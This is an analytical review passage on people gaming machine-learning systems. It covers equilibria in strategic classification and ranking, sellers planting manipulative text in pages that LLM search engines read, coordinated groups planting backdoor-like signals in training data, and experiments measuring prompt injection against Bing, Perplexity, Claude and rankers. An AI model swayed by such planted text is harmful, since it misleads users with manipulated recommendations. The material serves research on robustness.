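If Φ has a single peak, there is only one equilibrium. Hossain and colleagues show that three conditions guarantee this: each person's own cost grows with the square of the change she makes, harms are symmetric, and the total harm to each person is a smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) function of everyone's changes. The conditions on cost and harm can be loosened, as long as the sum of all costs and pairwise harms is smooth and strictly convex. Roughly, people's own costs have to be large enough compared with the harm they do one another. If there are several equilibria,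 the same rule and the same people could produce different outcomes, and a simulation might reach one that the real population never does.

When there is only one equilibrium, an institution can learn a good rule from examples. Each example is a whole game, such as one year's applicants with their true features and the right decision for each. For any candidate rule, the institution works out the equilibrium in every past year and counts the resulting errors. Hossain and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the rule with the fewest errors on past years will be close to the best possible in future years, even if the number of applicants varies. The number of examples needed increases with the number of features and the precision the institution wants. The number of applicants per year affects it only through how sharply the equilibrium shifts when the rule changes.

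However, the institution must know the cost and harm functions and have examples of people's true features, which gaming tends to hide. Symmetry is also a strong assumption, because a large publisher that floods a search engine with optimized pages harms a small blog more than the blog harms it.

Hossain and colleagues also ran simulations on artificial data. A classifier trained as though everyone were honest did badly once people gamed it. It did better when gaming was harder and did more harm to others, presumably because people then gamed less. It also did better with more people. The researchers suggest that the average harm is steadier in a larger group, but they leave the question open.

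### Competing for rank

Berkeley accepts about 15 percent of its applicants each year, and it would still accept about 15 percent if they all improved. In *Strategic ranking*, Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022) study what people do when rewards depend on rank in this way.

Each applicant has a skill that the school can't see, and chooses how much effort, *e*, to exert. Her score is her skill multiplied by *g*(*e*), where *g* has diminishing returns. The school ranks everyone by score and admits applicants at each rank with a probability it announced in advance. An applicant's welfare is her chance of admission minus a penalty for effort, *p*(*e*), which rises more and more steeply.

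Liu and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, almost all applicants have the same chance of admission as they would if the school ignored effort and ranked them by skill alone. They call this rank preservation.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Ann is more skilled than Bob, but Bob ends up with a higher score and a better chance of admission. Bob must have found it worthwhile to raise his score from Ann's level to his own. The same increase would take Ann less extra effort, because effort adds more to her score than to his. She would also be starting from a lower level of effort, where adding more is less of a burden. The reward for the increase is the same for both, so Ann would have found it worthwhile too and would have raised her score.

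Successful applicants still lose much of the value of their places to the competition. In their illustrations, Liu and colleagues use a school with places for 20 percent of applicants. Skills are evenly spread, scores grow with the square root of effort, and the burden of that effort grows with its square. If the school simply admits the top 20 percent, the other 80 percent make no effort, because the burden of catching up would exceed the value of a place. Those who get in make just enough effort to keep the others from trying. The burden of this effort equals the full value of the place for the last person admitted, and 41 percent of it for the top applicant. On average, successful applicants lose 65 percent of the value of their places defending positions they already held.

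In the previous section, the bank had to raise its cutoff to allow for gaming. A ranking makes this adjustment automatically, because the score needed for a place rises as everyone's scores rise. In Liu and colleagues' model, the school values effort for its own sake, but rank preservation would also hold if the effort went into stuffing résumés with keywords.

The result depends on everyone having the same cost function. If Bob could game at half Ann's cost, he might well overtake her. Liu and colleagues study a related case, in which some applicants come from poorer schools where the same skill and effort produce a lower score. Rewards then depend on skill multiplied by resources. Suppose half the applicants in the illustration come from such schools and score 20 percent lower for the same skill and effort. About 29 percent of the better-resourced applicants get in, compared with 11 percent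 of the others, although the two groups are equally skilled. Applicants from poorer schools who get in also have to work harder than equally skilled applicants from richer ones.

The school could reduce both the wasted effort and the gap by adding some randomness, for example through a lottery that gives each applicant in the top half a 40 percent chance. In the version with equal resources, this cuts spending on effort from 65 to 29 percent of the value of the places. In the version with unequal resources, it raises the admission rate for applicants from poorer schools from 11 to 18 percent.

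The school is worse off, since the average score of those it admits falls by half. But the average score of all applicants rises by about a quarter, because more people have a reason to try. Some randomness can even benefit the school. Liu and colleagues show that three levels of admission probability can beat strict ranking when a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest, because the extra level makes those few compete with each other.

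Rank preservation also depends on there being only one skill. With several skills and no diminishing returns, each applicant puts all her effort into whichever skill raises her total most, so competition favours specialists and can change who wins. If two skills count equally, an applicant with 6 in both starts ahead of one with 9 and 1, but she ends up behind because effort multiplies her rival's 9 and only her own 6.

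A tester who optimizes one application to such a school will see it rise, and a lone applicant could gain as much. But this doesn't show that the school will admit the wrong people once every applicant does the same. To find that out, the tester would need to know whether less deserving applicants can game the process more easily than others.

### Rivals who meet again and again

Sellers compete for the same customers month after month, so unlike applicants to a school, who compete once, they can punish a rival who starts to cheat. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models two sellers whose web pages an AI search engine reads before it recommends a product. Each month, a seller can plant text that manipulates the recommendation. The attack costs *c* and works with probability *p*. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller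 takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split the market, but its value falls to a fraction *β* of what it was because the answers get worse and users lose trust.

Suppose the market is worth 100 a month, an attack costs 5 and works 40 percent of the time, and two successful attacks reduce the market to 37.5. A seller then earns, on average:

| | Rival is honest | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
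| Seller is honest | 50 | 30 |
| Seller attacks | 65 | 40 |

Whatever the rival does, attacking pays better. Yet if both attack, each earns 40 instead of 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. (For measurements of a similar dilemma on Bing and Perplexity, see "Experiments that vary the number of manipulators".)

Repetition can make honesty worthwhile. Say each seller threatens to attack forever if the other attacks even once. A seller who breaks the peace gains 15 this month and loses 10 in every later month. Let *δ* be the weight that she gives to next month's income compared with this month's. Honesty is at least as good if

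50/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 65 + 40*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which works out to *δ* ≥ 0.6. A milder threat, to retaliate for one month and then forgive, requires more patience. The cheat gains 15 now and loses 20 next month, so *δ* must be at least 0.75.

Even patient sellers may not be honest, because attacking forever is also an equilibrium. If each expects the other to attack, neither gains by stopping. The threats also work only if sellers know when a rival has attacked. Hu assumes they do, but points out that real sellers see only rankings, citations and visitor numbers, which would make honesty harder to sustain.

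Hu shows that making attacks fail more often, the obvious defence, can be useless over a wide range of success rates. In the example, sellers with *δ* = 0.5 are too impatient for the threat of permanent retaliation to work. The table gives such a seller's total gain from attacking first and facing that retaliation, compared with both sellers staying honest, with later months discounted by *δ*.

| Success rate of attacks | Gain from attacking first |
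|---|---|
| 100% | 8.75 |
| 80% | 10 |
| 60% | 8.75 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 20% | −1.25 |

In this example, cutting the success rate from 100 to 60 percent leaves the incentive to attack unchanged, and cutting it to 80 percent strengthens it. A less reliable attack gains the attacker less in the first month, but it also does less damage to the market in the endless mutual attacks that follow. Attacking stops being worthwhile only when the success rate is below about 23 percent. A developer who measured robustness by the attack success rate would therefore record a large improvement long before sellers had any reason to behave differently.

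These numbers assume that both sellers' attacks are always equally likely to work. If a seller could improve her own attack at no extra cost without improving her rival's, she would always want to. The finding therefore applies best to defences that weaken everyone's attacks equally.

The cost of attacks in practice is also unclear. Hu takes computing costs of $15 to $450 from earlier experiments and compares them with a profit of $1,000 to $100,000 from the relevant searches. On those figures, an attack costs between 0.015 and 45 percent of the profit at stake, a range wide enough that almost any attack could be worth trying, or almost none.

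### Groups that coordinate

People can also game a system together by changing the data it learns from. One person among millions has almost no influence on a trained model, but a small organized group can have a lot. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large the group has to be.

Suppose a share *α* of the people in the training data belong to the group. They agree on a signal, such as an unusual formatting mark in their résumés, and they want the model to give a particular label to anyone who uses it. Each member adds the signal to her own record and, if she can, changes her label to the one the group wants. This is a backdoor like those in the first section, except that ordinary users plant it together.

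The group's success *S*(*α*) is the probability that the model gives the target label to a randomly chosen person who adds the signal. For a classifier that is optimal on the data it sees,

*S*(*α*) ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*)/*α*) · Δ · *ξ*.

Here *ξ* is the share of ordinary records that already carry the signal. Δ measures how strongly those records point to a different label, and is at most 1.

The bound follows from the fact that an optimal classifier gives each set of features the label that most often goes with it. Among records with the signal, those from the group all carry the target label, and their weight is *α*. Everyone else's records have a weight of at most (1 − *α*)*ξ*, and they favour another label over the target by a margin of at most Δ. The group can fail only on versions of the signal where outsiders' records outweigh its own, and the formula limits how common those versions can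 be.

If one ordinary résumé in 1,000 already has the mark and Δ is 1, a group of 1 percent is guaranteed a success rate of 90 percent, because its members outnumber the other users of the mark by about ten to one. For a group of 0.2 percent, the guarantee drops to 50 percent, and for 0.1 percent it is almost zero. A rarer mark would let a smaller group succeed.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills. The signal was a rarely used dash after every 20th word. When group members could change both text and labels, they reliably controlled the model's output with less than 0.5 percent of the training data (fewer than 125 résumés).

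Real freelancers often can't change their labels, so in a second version, only people who already had the target label added the dash. About 10 percent of them had to do this (1 to 5 percent of all résumés, depending on the skill) for the model to reliably include the target skill among its tags for résumés with the dash. Even then, the model didn't consistently rank that skill first.

Adding random errors to the training labels made this second strategy much more effective, as the theory predicts, because the rest of the résumé then gave weaker evidence for other labels. Training the model for longer also made it easier for the group to steer. But the platform in these experiments never looked for the signal. A real platform might notice hundreds of résumés with the same odd dash and filter the dash out.

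Getting people to join is a separate problem. Suppose that joining costs *c* and brings a benefit of *S*(*α*), while those who stay out still get a fraction *γ* of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if

*S*(*α*) > *c*/(1 − *γ*).

If *c* is 0.2 and *γ* is 0.5, the group needs a success rate above 40 percent before anyone has a selfish reason to join. In the example with the mark, 0.17 percent of people are enough to guarantee that rate. A smaller group may need subsidies or idealists, but everyone wants to join once the group passes this size. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives bounds that members can calculate from their pooled data, so a group can estimate its chances before it acts.

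Several groups may try this at the same time. In experiments on text classification and recommendation, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100 percent alone to nearly 25 percent when a second group was active. Groups also sometimes helped each other by accident. The outcome depends partly on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree, according to *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025).

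### Substitutes and complements

Whether a one-attacker test overstates or understates the incentive to game depends on how one person's gaming affects another's. Let *s* be the adoption rate, and define the gain from gaming as

*G*(*s*) = payoff from gaming − payoff from not gaming, when a share *s* of the others game.

A one-attacker test measures *G*(0). If *G* falls as *s* rises, people's actions are what economists call substitutes, and the test overstates the incentive to game when gaming is common. If *G* rises with *s*, the actions are complements, and the test understates that incentive.

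The book-buying families are a clear case of substitutes, since the gain drops from $360 to $40. In the example with two sellers, attacking is worth 15 against an honest rival and 10 against one who attacks. The drop is steeper with more sellers. Hu extends the model to any number of sellers, but the formula gives every attacker a successful attacker's share, even if her attack fails. The table below corrects this, keeping the market at 100, the cost at 5 and the success rate at 40 percent, with ten sellers who would earn 10 each if all were honest.

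| Number of attackers | Each attacker earns | Each honest seller earns | Chance that at least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 6 | 40% |
| 5 | 14 | 0.8 | 92% |
| 10 | 5 | – | 99% |

The first attacker gains 31 by attacking, and the tenth gains about 5. Hu concludes that honesty becomes easier to sustain when there are many attackers, because each of them earns less. But Hu is comparing what an attacker earns with what she would earn in a market where everyone is honest. A seller surrounded by nine attackers earns 0.1 if she stays honest and 5 if she joins them, so she will probably join them.

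A test with one attacker would show the search engine giving users manipulated recommendations 40 percent of the time, but with ten attackers it would do so nearly always. Testing with one attacker can therefore understate how often the system fails, while overstating how much an attacker gains.

The coordinated groups are an example of complements. If one freelancer adds an odd dash to her résumé, nothing happens, and a tester who tried it would report that the model was robust. The tester would miss the danger because the gain from the dash is close to zero until the group nears its critical size.

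Limited enforcement can have a similar effect. In Hossain and colleagues' example, more cheating leads to more audits, which makes cheating less attractive. But if the university can audit only 50 applications and knows which ones look suspicious, a cheater's chance of being audited falls from 50 percent when there are 100 suspicious applications to 5 percent when there are 1,000. Whether acts of cheating are substitutes or complements here depends on the auditing budget.

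Imitation can also create complements. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, consider people who expect similar applicants to get similar decisions. A rejected applicant looks for someone like her who got in, and changes her features to match. What she can do therefore depends on who else has succeeded, so a model in which each person responds only to the rule will miss it. Each new success can give more people an example to copy, while a lone test applicant has nobody to imitate. (AI agents can copy one another too; see "AI agents that learn exploits from one another".)

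Some interactions are neither, such as the first section's contest for ten interviews. Adding keywords puts an applicant five points ahead when nobody else does it, and keeps her from falling five points behind when everybody else does. The incentive is about the same in both cases, so people may keep adding keywords long after it stops putting anyone ahead.

The type of interaction can also change as adoption grows. Members of a coordinated group help one another until the model has learned the signal, after which another member adds almost nothing. If a rival group then pushes a different label for the same signal, each group reduces the other's success. A test at a single adoption rate can't reveal these changes.

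## Experiments that vary the number of manipulators

Two research groups have run the same AI search task with one manipulator and then with several. In this task, a search engine finds web pages, and a language model reads them and writes an answer that recommends or cites some of them. Site owners may edit their pages to get them recommended or cited, a practice usually called generative engine optimization.

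In one group's experiments, everyone loses when everyone manipulates, while in the other group's, the gains shrink to zero. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers measure outcomes.

### When everyone manipulates, everyone loses

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested the early-2024 versions of Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They put up 50 web pages about made-up cameras, books and news outlets. Some pages also contained text, aimed at the language model, that promoted the page's own product at the expense of others.

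The simplest experiment had two similar cameras. Without manipulation, Bing always recommended both. With manipulation on one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since Bing had already recommended it every time, the gap came entirely from Bing recommending the other camera less often, at most 40 percent of the time.

This is a spillover effect, in which one party's manipulation changes the outcome for another party that did not manipulate. A tester who counted only the manipulated camera's recommendations would have found no benefit from the attack. But if Bing still always recommends that camera, and buyers split evenly among the products Bing recommends, the manipulator's share of sales rises from 50 to 80 percent.

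Manipulation also helped unknown products against famous ones. When made-up cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the made-up camera 34.0 percent of the time without manipulation and 59.4 percent with it. The figure for the real cameras was 57.9 percent.

Nestaas and colleagues then took four competing book listings and varied how many were manipulated. An honest owner could get more recommendations by manipulating their listing too, however many others already did. But when several listings were manipulated, the four together got fewer recommendations than when all were honest. This is the prisoner's dilemma described in the previous section, measured on real search engines. Perplexity, which the researchers ran with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, often refused to recommend anything when it found several manipulated pages.

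All four owners can lose at once because Bing and Perplexity may recommend four books, one, or none. How much an owner loses in sales is less clear, because a reader who gets no recommendation may give up or may look through the four books herself and buy one.

The researchers saw a related pattern with plugins, outside services that a chatbot can call. One of several competing news plugins was described as neutral and drew on many news sources. Claude 3 Opus normally chose this plugin, but a single manipulative rival could displace it. When several rivals manipulated, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin from the start. With that model, a plugin always gained by manipulating, but the plugins got fewer calls overall when several manipulated.

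The effect of adding manipulators depended on the model, even with the same manipulation and the same kind of rivals. For Claude, a test with one manipulator would exaggerate the harm to users, because adding others often restored the choice Claude would have made without manipulation. The same test of GPT-4 Turbo would not show the loss of calls that comes with competition.

A page could also promote or suppress other people's pages, but on Bing this worked in at most 25 percent of attempts, compared with 95 to 100 percent for a page that promoted itself. Targeting other pages worked best when the manipulated page was the last one the model read, whereas site owners normally want to come first. In 80 percent of the successful cases, Bing's answer didn't mention the page responsible, so the threats of retaliation that keep sellers honest in the previous section would be hard to carry out.

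### Why the gains fall to zero

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested milder methods on a much larger scale, with about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. The queries cover six domains: retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. A respectable site owner might use any of the methods, which include adopting a more confident tone, adding statistics and using simpler language. Another method, called LLM guidance, puts a summary written for language models at the top of the document.

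For each product query, a language model reads up to ten descriptions in no particular order and recommends the best five. For the other queries, it writes an answer that cites its sources. The researchers record how many places a document moves up in the citation order after its owner adopts a method.

A lone adopter usually gained nothing. Using GPT-4o-mini, Puerto and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain. (They count nine methods, but their results table has ten, which would make 60 combinations.) The largest gain was 0.36 places, from LLM guidance on retail products. That guidance left 61.0 percent of products where they were, raised 26.2 percent and lowered 12.8 percent.

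Putting an unedited product description first in the list that the model reads raised it by 2.77 places. If the model reads pages in the order of ordinary search results, a shop owner would therefore do better by ranking higher in those results than by editing her text.

Some methods did harm, which the significance test missed because it was designed to detect only improvements. When the researchers used Claude 3.5 Haiku instead, no method gave a significant gain, and all ten lowered the average position of retail products, by 0.29 to 0.82 places. The conference abstract of *C-SEO Bench* is accordingly more negative than the earlier version's, and reports that most methods often push documents down.

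For the two best methods, in retail and video games, the researchers also raised the adoption rate, *α*, from one document in ten to all ten. Let *r*₀ be a document's place in the order of citation when nobody adopts the method, and *r*(*α*) its place when a share *α* of the documents adopt it. The average gain is

Δ(*α*) = average of *r*₀ − *r*(*α*) over the adopters,

taken first within each query and then across queries. If Δ is 1, adopters move up one place on average. To sum up a method in one number, Puerto and colleagues use the area under this curve,

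∫₀¹ Δ(*α*) d*α*,

which they approximate from the adoption rates they tested. They intend it for owners who don't know how many others will use the method.

The gain from a method fell steadily as more documents adopted it, and was close to zero when all of them did. Puerto and colleagues conclude that optimization is a zero-sum game, in which one document gains at the expense of others.

But Δ(1) would be zero whatever the method did. Suppose the model cites all ten documents both before and after the change. Their places are the numbers from 1 to 10 each time, which always add up to 55, so the average change is zero.

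The steady fall to zero may not mean much either. Suppose a method raises an adopter's chance of ranking above any non-adopter by 4 percentage points and makes no difference on average between two adopters. A document's place is one plus the number of documents ranked above it, so each non-adopting rival improves an adopter's place by 0.04 on average.

| Adopters out of ten | Average change for adopters | Average change for the rest |
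|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.36 | −0.04 |
| 5 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 9 | +0.04 | −0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

The method's strength and the incentive to use it (the *G* of the previous section) stay the same as more agents adopt it. The first adopter goes from 0 to +0.36, and the tenth goes from −0.36 to 0, the same improvement. Δ(*α*) falls only because it compares adopters with a world in which nobody adopts, so a reader who saw only the Δ curve might wrongly think that late adopters had little reason to adopt.

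For a method like this one, an owner also learns nothing new from the area under the curve, because the area between one adopter and ten would always be 45 percent of a lone adopter's gain. Here that area is 0.16. A measured curve is informative where it departs from the straight line. For example, a gain that drops faster than the line would suggest that the method itself works less well once many pages use it.

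The model recommends only five of the ten products, and Puerto and colleagues don't define the place of a product it leaves out. They must have assigned one, because they report an average gain of 2.77 places. If they had counted only the five recommended products, the average starting place would be 3, and moving to first place would gain at most 2.0 places on average. If every omitted product counts as sixth, the average starting place is 4.5 and a gain of 2.77 is possible.

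Δ(1) is still zero with this change, because the ranks of five recommended products and five in sixth place add up to 45 before and after manipulation. It can differ from zero only if the model recommends a different number of products, as happens when Claude 3 Opus refuses. Refusals matter a great deal to users, but their effect on Δ would depend on an arbitrary choice about how to score missing products. It is also normal for a page to be omitted. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that only 15 percent of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its final answers.

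The two groups' results are therefore compatible. Nestaas and colleagues counted recommendations, the total number of which can fall, while Puerto and colleagues counted places in a list, which are fixed in number as long as the list stays the same length. "Zero-sum" fairly describes the competition between owners for places, but it doesn't describe the effect on users. Shoppers might be better off if all ten sellers wrote clearer descriptions, and worse off if all ten exaggerated.

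### Adjusting to what rivals do

The owners in these experiments all use a fixed method. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask which method an owner should choose after seeing her rivals' pages.

Each query comes with five pages. The researchers measure a page's visibility by the number of words in the answer's sentences that cite it, giving more weight to sentences near the start. An average page scores about 20, so the score behaves like a percentage share of the answer. The researchers track one page while rewriting zero to four of its rivals. They rewrite some rivals with a random mixture of 15 methods, some by adding quotations, and some by following rules from an earlier system called AutoGEO.

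When gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers, an unedited page had a visibility score of 20.03 if its rivals were unedited too. Its average score across all five adoption rates was 17.99, or about 17.5 excluding the rate of zero. Rivals' editing therefore reduced the page's visibility by roughly an eighth on average.

Subtracting an untouched page's score from a rewritten page's gives the gain from rewriting. Here are some examples for gpt-oss-120b:

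| Method | Gain with untouched rivals | Gain averaged over adoption rates |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening the text | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Adding statistics | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Clearer formatting | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Adding quotations | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Choosing methods after reading rivals' pages | 12.6 | 11.9 |

With competition, the best single method changed from shortening the text to making its formatting clearer. Shortening's lead without competition was small compared with the variation between runs, but formatting's lead with competition was not. Adding quotations, which some rivals were also doing, became less useful. However, when Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, adding quotations was the best single method with or without competition, so an owner's best choice doesn't always depend on her rivals.

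Rewriting a page still helped when rivals rewrote theirs. For 12 of the 15 single methods, the gain on gpt-oss-120b was larger with competition than without. On Llama-3.3-70B, most gains were slightly smaller with competition. Rewritten pages became less visible as more rivals rewrote theirs, but the incentive to rewrite was much closer to the constant incentive in the example with ten documents than to one that disappears as adoption grows.

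The last row of the table shows the researchers' own system, in which a small language model reads the query and all five pages, then picks one of the 32,768 possible combinations of the 15 methods. For each training example, the researchers measured the visibility that up to 50 combinations produced. They then trained the model to prefer the best combination to a similar one that did clearly worse.

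When no rival pages had been rewritten, this system raised a page's score to 32.62, compared with 27.95 for the best earlier system. Its score fell by 11.4 percent as the adoption rate rose from zero to 80 percent, the slowest decline of any method. The score didn't fall significantly until more than one of the four rival pages had been rewritten. At 80 percent adoption, pages rewritten with a single method were less visible than pages had been when none were rewritten.

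An increase of more than 60 percent in visibility seems to conflict with the idea that optimization hardly works. The results differ partly because Puerto and colleagues tested simpler methods. They also measured how early the model cites a page, which may not change even when the page fills more of the answer.

Sourirajan and colleagues also had a language model rate the results. Faithfulness to the original page fell from 8.29 without rewriting to 4.90 with their system, and the accuracy of attributions fell from 6.15 to 4.18, though the answers covered more key points. The researchers point out that these ratings can't distinguish an invented claim from a true one that the rewriting added, and that their instructions forbade inventing things. Still, an owner who optimizes for visibility has little reason to care whether an added claim is true, even though it matters to readers.

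The rivals in this experiment stay fixed, so the system finds something close to a best response to them. If all five owners used it, each would face rivals who were adapting too, and they couldn't all gain 11.9 points because their shares must add up to about 100.

### Whether newer models are still easy to manipulate

Bing and Perplexity have changed since 2024, so their exact rates are mainly of historical interest. Two studies from 2026 tested later models.

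Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, examine language models that sort search results by relevance. They began with a single manipulator. The model compared two or four documents, and the researchers then added manipulative text to one it hadn't ranked first. On one set of queries, GPT-4.1-mini put the manipulated document first 97.5 to 100 percent of the time in five of six set-ups, and 40 percent of the time in the sixth. Larger models were generally easier to manipulate than smaller ones from the same family.

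Next, they manipulated every irrelevant document among the top 100 search results for each query. They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. For Llama-3.3-70B, the score fell from 0.73 to as little as 0.07. The keyword search that supplied the documents scored 0.51, so using the language model made the ranking far worse than keeping the keyword search's order.

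Manipulation barely affected Flan-T5, an older family of models. The larger of the two versions scored 0.69 without manipulation and 0.69 to 0.71 with it. Yin and colleagues attribute this to Flan-T5's design, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer, but they didn't isolate the cause. Flan-T5 also couldn't produce valid output when they asked it to sort a whole list at once.

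Unlike Δ(*α*), this score measures harm to users, because it depends on which documents come first. But the researchers manipulated only irrelevant documents, which makes the test close to a worst case. If the owners of relevant pages also manipulated theirs, some of the damage might cancel, as it did in the first section when the applicants all added keywords to their résumés. The researchers didn't test that, or cases where more than one but not all of the irrelevant documents were manipulated.

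The other study is more recent but has only one manipulator. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked recommendations of real businesses and services. They saved the web pages each model had found and let an attacking model edit one of them. The attacker saw the new ranking after each edit and had up to 20 tries to get its chosen business to the top.

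The 124 trials covered 23 kinds of edit, and 62 of them succeeded. The successful edits worked 80.5 percent of the time on average when the researchers reused them in fresh sessions. Ordinary-looking claims about a business generally did better than instructions to the model. A filter that searches for hidden commands would therefore miss many of the edits that work, and one that blocks unsupported praise would probably also block a good deal of normal advertising.

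These results show that a single page could still manipulate production models in 2026, but not how often the models would fail if five hotels tried the same thing. The models might favour whichever hotel made the boldest claims, discount all five, or refuse to answer. The earlier experiments produced more than one of these reactions.

### Choosing to manipulate, and being found

In all of these experiments, the researchers decide who manipulates, so they can measure what an owner gains at a given adoption rate, but not which rate would result if owners chose for themselves. To predict that, they would also need to know what manipulation costs. In the example with ten documents, adopting the method is worth 0.36 places at every adoption rate. If all owners have the same costs and value a place equally, either everyone adopts it or nobody does. If costs vary, the owners with low costs adopt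 it and the others accept a lower place.

It also matters which owners choose to manipulate. Puerto and colleagues picked their lone adopters at random, while Yin and colleagues applied the manipulation to every irrelevant document and no relevant one. Real populations are probably somewhere in between. The seller of an inferior camera may have more to gain from manipulation, but the seller of a good one may have a larger marketing budget. The same adoption rate could harm users a lot if the manipulators mostly sell inferior cameras, and very little if they mostly sell good ones.

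The experiments also mostly skip the step in which a search engine finds the pages. Nestaas and colleagues told Bing and Perplexity to look on the researchers' own website, and the later studies gave the documents directly to the model. In one exception, Nestaas and colleagues added a note to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about their work. Both search engines repeated the claim when asked an ordinary question about the laboratory. Unlike most pages, however, that page already ranked near the top for such questions.

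Products in Puerto and colleagues' study gained so much from being first among the pages the model read that owners who could choose where to direct their effort might well put most of it into getting their pages found. Their competition would then change which pages the model reads as well as what those pages contain. An edit that makes the model favor a page could even backfire if it makes the page harder for the search engine to find.

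## Simulated content providers adapting over many rounds

In the studies in the previous section, researchers decided how many pages to edit, edited them once and recorded the result. Real site owners and their rivals can look at the new ranking and edit again. In repeated simulations, the simulated owners see some results each round and revise their pages, and the next ranking uses the revised pages. An edit that works in round 1 may fail by round 10 because everyone has copied it.

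*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of research on AI search optimization, argues that tests with a single owner can't predict an equilibrium. A repeated simulation lets researchers see whether the editing dies down, and whether users are better or worse off when it does.

### Copying the winner

The first experiments of this kind used students. Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and their colleagues, mostly at the Technion in Israel, have organized ranking competitions for years. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes one in which students wrote texts of up to 150 words for a search query and earned bonus marks if their texts ranked highly. The students could read every text in the ranking but didn't know the ranking formula, and they could revise their own texts after each round.

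Past rankings were the students' only clue to the formula, so they copied from whatever had just ranked first. This makes sense for each student, but the group can end up copying something bad. Economists call this an information cascade, in which the first few people choose poorly and later ones ignore their own knowledge and follow the crowd.

In *Driving the Herd*, Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) deliberately set off cascades of imitation by planting a text at the top of the ranking, whatever its score. In some competitions the planted text was very short, and in others it contained the search terms but didn't answer the query. The students competing in the rankings shifted their own texts in the same direction. A test with only one attacker would count the planted page as one success and miss the pages that imitate it.

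In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) replaced the students with language models. Four or five agents competed on each of 30 queries for 30 rounds. All the agents in a competition ran on the same small model and differed only in their assigned persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. The same five researchers also published a simulator of this kind, called LEMSS.

The texts grew more alike over time. When the agents ran on Gemma 2, only about half of the five texts in a ranking were still distinct at the end. Telling agents that ran on Llama 3.1 not to copy kept more texts distinct, but in most rounds human raters found the top-ranked texts less relevant and lower in quality.

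Mordo and colleagues conclude that language models copy more than people do, but the evidence is thin. After seven rounds, an average of 3.8 out of 4 texts were distinct in the student competition, compared with 3.6 to 3.75 in the agent competitions. Four students also differ from one another more than four copies of Llama do.

They also found that the course of the competition depended heavily on which model wrote the texts and hardly at all on the ranking formula. The result of a test with a simulated population may therefore depend more on the model that plays the population than on the ranker under test.

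There is some evidence that real websites behave similarly. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that archived web pages changed over time much as the students' texts did, though there was no evidence that the pages' owners were trying to rank for the queries studied.

### Whether the editing stops

Competition for a single prize can go on forever. Suppose two site owners, Ann and Beth, compete for one citation worth $95, which goes to whoever has edited her page more. Each edit moves the page further from what its owner wants to say, which costs her $10 for as long as the edit stays. Ann makes one edit, Beth makes two, Ann raises her total to three, and so on until Ann has made nine and nets $5. Beth would lose money with ten edits, so she restores her original page. Ann now needs only one edit to keep the citation, so she undoes the other eight. Then Beth makes two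 edits, and the cycle repeats.

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, work out when this happens in AI search. In their model, a page is a point in a space where nearby points have similar content. The AI's answer is a point too, a mixture of the *k* pages closest to the question and what the AI already knows. Each owner's payoff is

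her share of the credit − *λ* × (distance from her original page),

where *λ* is how much she minds changing it. Owners take turns to make any change that raises their own payoff, and the process converges if it reaches an equilibrium.

Whether the process converges depends on how the platform divides the credit. When the page closest to the answer got all the credit, hardly any simulations converged. If credit falls linearly with distance from the answer, and the answer draws on every page, the process provably converges because the game is a potential game, like the one with the families buying books.

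The guarantee no longer holds if the answer uses only the *k* closest pages, because a small edit can move a page into or out of that set and abruptly change everyone's payoff. Most real AI search systems work this way, since they can't read the whole web for each question.

Dekel and colleagues also tried a compromise called softmax, which gives every page some credit but favours the closer ones. It converged in every simulation that used all the pages, but they prove that it can cycle forever if it favours the closest page strongly enough. Each of these simulations had only five owners.

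A stable system isn't necessarily a good one. Giving all the credit to the closest page usually produced more relevant answers and citations than the smoother rules did, although owners had to change their pages more.

Measures against copying can also make a system less stable. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses two standard ways of adding variety to search results, both of which favour pages that differ from those ranked above them. With either method, page owners may never reach an equilibrium, presumably because a gap in coverage is no longer worth filling once another owner has filled it. The paper also introduces ranking rules that encourage variety and guarantee an equilibrium. *Competitive Retrieval* (Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) considers owners who want to rank for several queries at once, and finds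 that they too may never reach an equilibrium.

### Looking like a winner

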